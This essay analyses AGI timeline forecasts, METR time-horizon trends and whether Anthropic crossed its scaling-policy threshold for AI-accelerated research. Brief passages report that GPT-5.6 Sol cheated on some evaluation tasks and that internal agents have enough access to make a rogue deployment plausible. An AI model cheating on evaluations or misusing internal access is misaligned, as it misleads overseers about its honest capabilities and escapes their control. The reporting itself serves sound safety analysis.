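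A more general reason to expect poor performance is slow feedback. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather, whereas someone who predicts the arrival of AGI may get none for decades. Strong results on other questions therefore may not carry over to AGI dates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, the forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, a category that includes "when will this happen if nobody slows down?"

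Some of today's forecasters get feedback sooner because they revise their dates every few months and also predict intermediate steps, as *AI 2027* does.

### Revisions in opposite directions

For several years, most revisions moved the predicted dates earlier. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2041, and that Ajeya Cotra had recently moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. According to Ord, the average Metaculus forecast went from about 50 years away to about 5 over a five-year period.

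Some forecasters then moved their dates later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" moved from April 2027 to August 2028. The date moved 16 months later in 11 months, so the predicted event was further away at the end of the period than at the start.

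Kokotajlo moved in the opposite direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering.

Part of the change came from new measurements showing that the length of programming tasks AI could handle was growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. Another part came from judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80 percent reliability, but he reduced that to one year after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed his own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's,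 then corrected himself after rechecking his numbers and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

The next update, in August, changed little. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that Kokotajlo's estimated chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25 to 23 percent. The large change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi quotes Lifland saying that his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

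A new report should move a forecast if it is surprising, and METR's report clearly was. But Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending recent trends, and these gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The range understates the uncertainty because the methods aren't independent. For example, the method that gave the February date starts from METR's estimate for Anthropic, and another extends a chart that Anthropic published about its own work.

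Others drew different conclusions from the same month's evidence. Zvi thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below 50 percent, but not far below, and complains that people who were surprised should have believed the AI companies months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on messy real work than forecasts like these imply. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that a disaster kills very large numbers of people within six months. The magazine calls his view an outlier and says most people in the field expect such extreme risks to be years away.

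A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because someone who knows that next month's evidence will bring the date forward should bring it forward now. Changes of direction therefore aren't a sign of bad forecasting. The size of the November revision is more informative, because if one report can move a median by three years, the next could move it back just as far.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

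The most cautious recent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the expert panel's median chance of that was 80 percent. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

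The definition also requires the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession that is hard for AI to master could delay AGI by years.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
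| Kokotajlo, April 2026, in the AI Futures Project update | A company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Median of mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", which one system reaches by passing a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, in the forecast that Ord describes | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median of 2030 |
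| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | Median of 2038 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Part of this spread comes from differing definitions. Kokotajlo's own medians for automating programming and for matching top experts were about two years apart. Differing definitions also help explain how his date could move earlier while Metaculus's moved later, because AI can become much more useful to programmers without passing every test in a fixed set.

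But definitions don't explain why Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was 20 years earlier than the Institute's. The two events are similar, and his sounds harder if anything, because it requires AI to match *top* experts. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. They were answering the same question, yet their medians were very different, although Ord points out that their ranges overlapped a lot.

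The remaining disagreement is mostly about how quickly progress in programming and AI research will lead to progress in everything else. The Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to make the experts' date earlier, but good benchmark scores don't show how soon AI will outperform nearly all lawyers, managers and therapists at their jobs.

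### When a decision depends on a date

Suppose a planner gives dangerous AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2032. A safeguard against it takes three years to build. If work starts at the beginning of 2027, the safeguard will be ready before the danger with a probability of 70 percent. If work starts three years later, that falls to 50 percent. (Both figures include the possibility that the danger never arrives.)

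Waiting until 2030 to begin work would reduce protection by 20 percentage points, even though the safeguard would be finished by the planner's median year of 2032. If a safeguard takes only two weeks to install, the planner can wait for clearer signs of danger and still finish in time. Predicted dates therefore matter most for preparations that take years, such as building secure data centres, training specialists or negotiating a treaty.

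Waiting can have benefits too. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant dangers, so someone who spends a decade on one risk may learn that another was more important or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

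Nearsightedness can reverse the result for the safeguard, making it better to wait. Suppose a design chosen in 2027 has only a 50 percent chance of being right for the danger that appears. Starting in 2027 then gives a 35 percent chance of having a safeguard that is both ready and right. If waiting until 2030 raised the chance of the right design to 80 percent, starting then would give a 40 percent chance. Waiting is better only if it raises the chance of the right design above 70 percent.

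Some work is still better done early. Ord's examples include:

- changing a movement's direction before it has put its resources into the wrong problem
- gaining skills or influence that last
- recruiting and fundraising, because an hour spent on these early could bring a hundred hours of work later
- research with many stages that people can't do in parallel

A commenter on the essay objected that a movement needs real research to attract researchers, and that people often learn what matters by trying to solve a problem. Ord had partly anticipated this objection by accepting that some early research is valuable because it guides or attracts later work.

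His advice in 2014 depended on the predicted date of human-level AI. He cited a survey in which experts' median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent, and concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. With the earlier dates many forecasters give today, the same argument supports much more direct work on safeguards.

In 2026, Ord still wants people to prepare for both early and late arrival of AGI. He argues that governments and academics should put extra effort into preparing for early arrival, because the world would be least prepared for it. But he suspects that some AI safety professionals have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it. He once hesitated to write a book on existential risk because he feared AGI might be too close, but the book had time to have a real effect.

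Ord warns officials against using the uncertainty as a reason to choose whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against using it as a reason to wait until experts agree, because they may not agree until only crude emergency measures are left.

### When a named year passes

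Many people heard about *AI 2027* as a prediction that the world would change in 2027. Ord expects some of them to dismiss its writers, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, if the year passes without such a change. He says people tend to treat a predicted year as a deadline, whatever the forecaster meant by it.

Research on tornado warnings provides some evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas by the share of earlier warnings that had been false, controlling for other influences on casualties. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher. The natural explanation is that fewer people took shelter,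 though Simmons and Sutter didn't observe how individuals responded.

JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They ran four surveys with a total of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, where many warnings are false. People's estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate didn't predict whether they said they took protective action. People may not act the way they say they do in a survey, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it does suggest that the public doesn't keep accurate track of which warnings were false.

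These results apply only loosely to AI. Tornado warnings come often, from one official source, and responding to them means taking shelter for half an hour. AI forecasts come from many people who disagree, and acting on them could mean pausing a major industry. People are probably less forgiving of a mistake when the response is so disruptive. The studies also concern warnings of familiar events, whereas nobody has seen the event that AI forecasters describe.

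A predicted date that passes without the event may not have been a false alarm. Kokotajlo gave a 27 percent chance of expert-level AI by 2028, which left a 73 percent chance that it wouldn't arrive by then. Suppose someone initially trusts him as much as a sceptic who gave only 5 percent. If 2028 passes without such AI, their trust in the sceptic should rise from 50 to about 57 percent. That is a real change, but it would take several such misses, or one miss on a confident forecast, to justify dismissing a forecaster.

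### The cost of giving no date

Forecasters who refuse to name a date avoid embarrassment, but they can leave people with no reason to act at any particular time. This is a central concern of Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it.

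Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. The alarm works even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes him as saying that he can't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

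He argues that no equivalent exists for AGI. Even scientists working on a technology often think it is decades away when it is only five years away, so a lack of concern among experts is weak evidence of safety. A reader on MetaFilter objected that AI has had the opposite problem, since people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the reader had been alive. Both kinds of mistake have happened, and the failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database support the reader's objection. But no one can work out from past false alarms when AGI will arrive, and someone who learned from them only to ignore such predictions would ignore the correct one too.

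*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once expected to signal that AGI was near, such as winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has now done these things, but most people didn't take any of them as the signal. METR's report on Anthropic has come closer to being one. It led several forecasters to say publicly that they were frightened, which may make it easier for others to say so. But Mother Jones notes that it came out when the news was full of the American midterm elections, and the redactions gave sceptics a good reason not to react.

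Rough dates can't serve as a shared signal to act, because people disagree about them. A capability threshold partly solves this problem, since a company or government can agree in advance on what it will do when a model reaches it, whether that happens in 2027 or 2040. The threshold still needs to leave enough time to respond. If it gives one year's warning and the safeguard takes three years to build, somebody has to start building it earlier, based on a forecast.

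### Whether the arrival of AGI would matter

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the date of AGI deserves much less attention, because its arrival wouldn't suddenly change anything. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had unmistakably worked and affected the war almost immediately. They expect people to argue over whether a given system is AGI, and they think a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no new reason to act.

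They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds, each with a serious problem:

- Definitions by impact, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, depend on how society uses AI as well as on the system, so nobody can apply them in a laboratory.
- Definitions by internal workings, such as whether a system really understands the world, are very hard to test.
- Definitions by behaviour usually come down to benchmark scores, and a system can do well on benchmarks without being very useful.

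Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new technology spreads slowly through the economy. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change it, because firms had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged under 3 percent. They make a similar point about danger by distinguishing capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to affect. Developers can build a very capable system without letting it act unsupervised, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect both business incentives and regulation to discourage developers from giving it that freedom.

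Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that AGI would put most people out of work within a year. It offers less protection against catastrophe, which may not require widespread use. Someone making a pathogen needs only one capable model, however long hospitals and law firms take to adopt AI.

People who expect AI to speed up AI research similarly reply that the feedback could happen inside one company, which already has the computers, the staff and a strong incentive to use its newest models. In Zvi's summary, a superhuman AI researcher would soon help build AI that can do nearly everything else. The distinction between capability and power is also less reassuring inside a company, since METR found that companies already give internal agents enough access to make a small rogue deployment plausible.

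Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that such feedback would go very far, for two reasons. They expected innovation and its spread to continue at human speed, and they thought AI research would hit bottlenecks such as limited computing power, slow collection of real-world data, and researchers following fashionable ideas. But they conceded that they could be wrong, and that society needs early warning of AI improving itself. They said the date of AGI wouldn't provide this warning, because a system could meet a definition of AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse.

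The concession narrows the dispute considerably. Both sides could stop arguing about when AGI will arrive and instead track how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, supports those who expect strong feedback. METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to thezvi. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't yet check the evidence that would help most in settling the question.

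## How far trend lines can be trusted

Most forecasts about AI depend at least partly on a trend line. A forecaster plots past measurements against time, fits a line through them and extends it. On a chart where each step up the vertical axis is a doubling, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, which people can easily assume will continue. Anthropic also uses a trend in its safety policy, under which it plans stronger safeguards if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate.

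### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) gives a way to calculate how far wrong an extended trend line is likely to be. They studied 53 technologies, including solar panels, and treated the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The same mathematics works for a measure of performance that rises over time.

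To forecast several years ahead, they start from the latest value and add the estimated drift once for each year. The forecast can be wrong because random shocks accumulate, and also because the forecaster has only a limited record from which to estimate the drift. If the shocks are independent, the two sources of error add up as follows:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

- K is the standard deviation of the shocks, or how far a typical year departs from the trend.
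- τ (tau) is the number of years ahead.
- m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift.

The τ inside the brackets comes from the shocks, and τ²/m comes from the error in the drift. The drift error repeats every year, so it grows in proportion to τ, and its square grows with τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, the drift term is larger.

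Suppose, with invented numbers, that the length of task AI can handle doubles three times a year on average, and that the number of doublings in a given year typically differs from that average by one. A forecaster with a four-year record expects six doublings over the next two years, or 64-fold growth. The typical error is √(2 + 4/4), or about 1.7 doublings, where the 2 comes from shocks in the next two years and the 4/4 from estimating the trend with four years of data. Growth therefore has roughly a two in three chance of being between 19-fold and 210-fold. With only one year of data, the typical error would be about 2.4 doublings. Even an endless record would leave an error of 1.4 doublings, because past data can't be used to predict future shocks.

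Farmer and Lafond tested their method by forecasting from past dates, using only the data available then, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. The method worked well once they allowed for some dependence between shocks, which makes the errors larger than this simple formula implies. The τ² term also appears when a forecaster fits a line to the whole record, as people usually do for AI.

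### Three dates from one chart

The best-known trend line in AI shows METR's estimates of the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It gives models the same tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

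METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could do 320-minute tasks half the time. A working month is about 167 hours, almost exactly five doublings longer. METR gave three doubling times for the same series, each fitted from a different starting year, and they lead to very different dates for when a model could do month-long tasks at the same success rate.

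| Models included from | Doubling time | Month-long task |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | About February 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | About September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | About July 2028 |

The choice of starting year moves the date by 17 months, even if everyone agrees on every measurement.

By the formula, a two-year record gives a typical error about 25 percent larger than a seven-year record for a forecast two years ahead, provided the true rate of growth never changed. But if growth sped up in 2024, the longer record includes five years of slower progress, which makes the forecast more than a year too late. A forecaster who suspects a lasting change therefore has good reason to use the shorter record despite its extra noise. Choosing the starting year after looking at the chart is risky, because noisy data usually include some year that makes recent growth look dramatic.

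In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. If the full 20 percent applied to Opus 4.5, reaching a month-long task would take about a third of a doubling more, adding one month at the fastest rate and two at the slowest. This delay is small compared with the effect of the starting year.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't show which trend line is right. It came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, by which time the fastest trend implied a time horizon of about 9 hours and the slowest about 7. METR's estimate of 12 hours suggests acceleration, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The low end would mean no progress since Opus 4.5, and the high end would mean more than three and a half doublings in ten weeks.

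### When a model outgrows the test

The interval was so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 percent, evaluators need many tasks that the model can do and many that it can't. If the model can do nearly all the tasks, the curve crosses 50 percent somewhere beyond the longest ones, and the estimate is itself an extrapolation. In May, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

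How runs are scored can matter even more than the number of tasks. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest of METR's three rates. METR didn't consider the figures robust. Analysts can't use statistics to choose among them, because the choice depends on whether they want to know what the model can achieve or what it can be trusted to achieve honestly.

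Critics also object to the 50 percent standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it a low bar and notes that the chart doesn't address whether models are reliable. METR also publishes an 80 percent version. In February it estimated that Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 14.5 hours with 50 percent success (later revised to 12), but only about one hour with 80 percent success. The difference is nearly four doublings, so if both trends kept rising at the fastest rate, the 80 percent line would reach any given task length about eleven months after the 50 percent line. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against claims about what models can do today, but weaker against the claim that they are improving quickly.

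Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed its tasks using a very small and biased sample of people. If those people took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every model's time horizon would be double its true value, but the slope of the trend would still be right. If they were especially slow on the longest tasks, the slope would be wrong too, and extending the trend would increase the error.

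Witkin's other main criticism is that the tasks are unlike real work, as METR's own researchers had acknowledged. The tasks can be scored automatically, don't involve other agents, and rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. A model might improve steadily on such tasks but more slowly at a job where nobody has defined success and one mistake can ruin a week's work.

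### Progress on tests and progress at work

Companies have started to publish data that can test this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents finish the company's real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

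In these results, agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on real tasks that take a few hours, whereas METR's lowest reading for GPT-5.6 Sol was over 11 hours. This gap supports Naam's criticism of forecasts based on such charts. He adds that the gap is widening, because between June and October the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

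But OpenAI's figures show fast growth at lower success rates. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Unless the mix of tasks changed, the length of task they could finish about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is in line with METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, and possibly faster. So Naam has a good case that the benchmark overstates the level of ability, but his evidence of slow growth depends on requiring agents to work reliably. The 80 percent figures are relevant to an analyst worried about unreliable employees, but the lower success rates matter more for attackers, who can try many times and need only one success.

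METR has changed its tests in response to such problems. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements for publicly available models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

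The usual explanation is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because people may not know for months whether the choice was good. If this explanation is right, the time horizon is a good guide to how well models do tasks with checkable answers but a poor guide to how well they choose research directions, and AI research needs both abilities.

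METR has also tried measuring ability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that each further 1 percent of speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. Six models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The two best made the training about 1 and 1.5 percent faster.

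That is a modest result for AI systems that could supposedly do many hours of human work. METR stressed that its estimate of what the human work cost is very uncertain, and the contest was already highly optimised when the models started. Still, a measure that includes the cost of failed ideas is closer to what a company cares about than whether a model passes a fixed task.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

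The speed of AI research matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to prepare for each new ability. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, it tests for this only in AI research. A model could reach the threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Otherwise, Anthropic would consider the threshold reached if both of these conditions held:

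- It observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate has to be double what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
- Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend, if it continues, seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

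"Double the rate" means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together normally have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale each year. At double the rate, the yearly increase is 81-fold rather than 18-fold, because the scale is multiplied by nine twice.

According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity also doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. The distinction matters because the productivity figures are much larger. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the code is of equal quality, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. The Indian Express reported that, in informal polls, employees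 using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

Such a figure could be compatible with much slower overall progress. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for experiments to run. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54 percent, of the original time, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast unless the experiments also ran faster or researchers needed fewer of them.

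### Public and private models

METR's November study measured the pace directly, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model abilities. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

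The result depends partly on which models an analyst includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that Anthropic's own system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

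A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration look the same at first but diverge later. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year. After one year, a one-time jump of 15 points on top of normal growth gives a gain of 30 points, and so does a doubling of the rate. After two years, the gain is 45 points with the jump and 60 with the doubled rate. If an analyst has only one year of data, the newest models are the best evidence for telling the two apart, and at Anthropic those were mostly unreleased.

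There was a plausible reason to expect only a one-time jump. In May, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. A company that builds a much larger model than usual gets some of its future progress early, but it can't repeat that increase every few months. Todd thought this kind of explanation was more likely than AI having made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast.

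Both explanations can also be partly true. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data quite well. He also noticed that two unreleased models share dates with public ones, and inferred that they are versions of the same underlying models. If he is right, the chart contains less independent evidence than its number of points suggests.

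The trend also depends on whether the analyst counts one company or all of them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. So progress across the industry, measured by the best public score, barely accelerated during the year in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

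The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, attributes the industry's acceleration in 2024 to OpenAI, whose models pulled ahead and set most of the records. On this account, Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their growth also roughly doubled and they caught up. Because Anthropic was catching up, its acceleration didn't speed up the industry a second time. Someone following the industry's best public models would report steady growth, someone following Anthropic would report a doubling, and both could be correct.

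### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

People who had seen much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. Anthropic's public August Risk Report said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, with a central estimate just below a twofold acceleration. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called an overall acceleration above twofold "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

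In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling, and thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. By November, METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed it. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's policy, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised a report on where the company stands.

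The estimate is 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true rate could be above or below 2. The interval is also too narrow because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models, as Brinsa explains. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

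The baseline is uncertain too. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look more impressive than it was. The policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* extended period before AI contributed significantly, so a slow baseline would make the threshold seem nearer than it is. But METR also warned that with further automation, the comparison could underestimate how fast progress is becoming.

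The second condition, about the cause, is easier to meet because automation only has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October, though it thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In interviews, one Anthropic researcher said AI help had led staff to try many more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

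nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance explains the change. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, because they weren't good enough then. The common explanation was a new method of training models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for correct answers. Anthropic may simply have applied the method on a large scale a year later. This is a serious alternative, because it explains both accelerations with one cause. But a similar pattern doesn't prove a common cause, and Rodriguez reports METR's view that a research breakthrough could have started Anthropic's acceleration without explaining why it lasted. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't judge between the two explanations.

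Anthropic may have crossed the threshold, but the published evidence doesn't settle whether it has. If an index that normally rises 15 points a year starts rising at 30, it will be less than 4 points above the old trend after three months, and one unusually good model could produce a gap of that size. A company that waits until the data rule out any speedup smaller than a doubling will therefore act long after the rate has doubled. It could instead begin expensive preparations when it estimates that the rate has reached a lower multiple, such as 1.5 times the old one, or when it thinks there is a one in four chance that the rate has doubled. Anthropic's policy leaves room for this, since it says that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

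### When trends break

Farmer and Lafond's formula can't predict a change in the drift, because it assumes the drift is constant. Someone who extended the industry's trend in April 2024 would have predicted only about half the growth that followed on Epoch's index. The shocks before that date contained no sign of the new training method.

For *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for abrupt breaks in nearly 40 historical trends. It found ten events that each produced, in a single step, at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. These cases show that very large breaks happen, but not how often, because the researchers concentrated on trends where they or others already suspected a break.

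The most striking example was the atomic bomb, which advanced energy released per kilogram by several thousand years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts found no clear break in energy released per dollar, so an analyst watching only the cost of explosives could have missed the change. This is a good reason to follow several measures of AI at once, including costs, success on real work and the results of tests that need judgement.

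Evaluators who use trends for safety decisions can also limit how far ahead they look. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it also extended the trend in capabilities to judge the risks from later models. It looked only six months ahead and stated that its conclusion assumed no break in the trend. With a six-year record, the formula gives a typical error over six months that is about a third of the error over three years. The remaining danger is a sudden break, and the best protection is to keep measuring and agree in advance on what result would cancel the forecast.

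### Trends and choices

Describing technological change as a trend can make it sound as if nobody has any choice about it. Critics call this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. An official who takes "AI will do a month's work by 2027" as a fact about nature may see no point in trying to change it.

A trend line reflects what people chose to fund, build and release. Airliners got faster for decades until Concorde crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound, but no supersonic airliner has carried paying passengers since 2003. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961, and nobody has tested a larger one. Engineers knew how to continue both trends, but airlines found supersonic flight too expensive and armies had little use for bigger bombs.

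People can also keep a trend going by believing in it. For years, chip manufacturers and their suppliers decided what to build next using a shared industry roadmap based on Moore's law, the forecast that chips would keep improving at a steady rate. Each firm had reason to keep up because it expected the others to do so. An AI company that believes its rivals' systems will double in ability every few months has a similar reason to hurry.

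Allan Dafoe defended a limited form of determinism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that economic and military competition can push societies towards the same technologies, whatever their members would prefer. On this account, people can still refuse a powerful technology, but societies that do so lose ground to those that adopt it. A trend would then be hardest to change when rivals are competing fiercely, and easier when they can make an agreement and check that everyone is keeping it.

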